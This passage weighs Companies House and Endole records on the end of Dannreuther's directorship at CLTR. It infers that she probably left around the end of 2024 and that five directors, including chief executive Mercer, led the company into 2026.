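The notice ending Dannreuther's appointment is explicit and gives a date, though two other records don't match it. A stored copy of the Companies House list of officers still shows Dannreuther as active, but it omits Overödder and Millett, so it must predate the change. Endole's summary counts six officers, when the filings leave five. Given the notice, the summary was most likely out of date.

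Dannreuther most probably left CLTR at the end of 2024. The end of her directorship doesn't prove that she left her job on the same day, because people can leave a board and stay on the staff. CLTR's team list from April 2026 doesn't name her, so she had left by then. There is no known public announcement of her departure, stated reason for it or later job.

Mercer, the founder who stayed, had been chief executive since at least 2021 and was still a company director in September 2025, alongside Overödder, Millett, Parr and Rickard. Filings up to that month show no further change to the board, so these five probably led the company into 2026.
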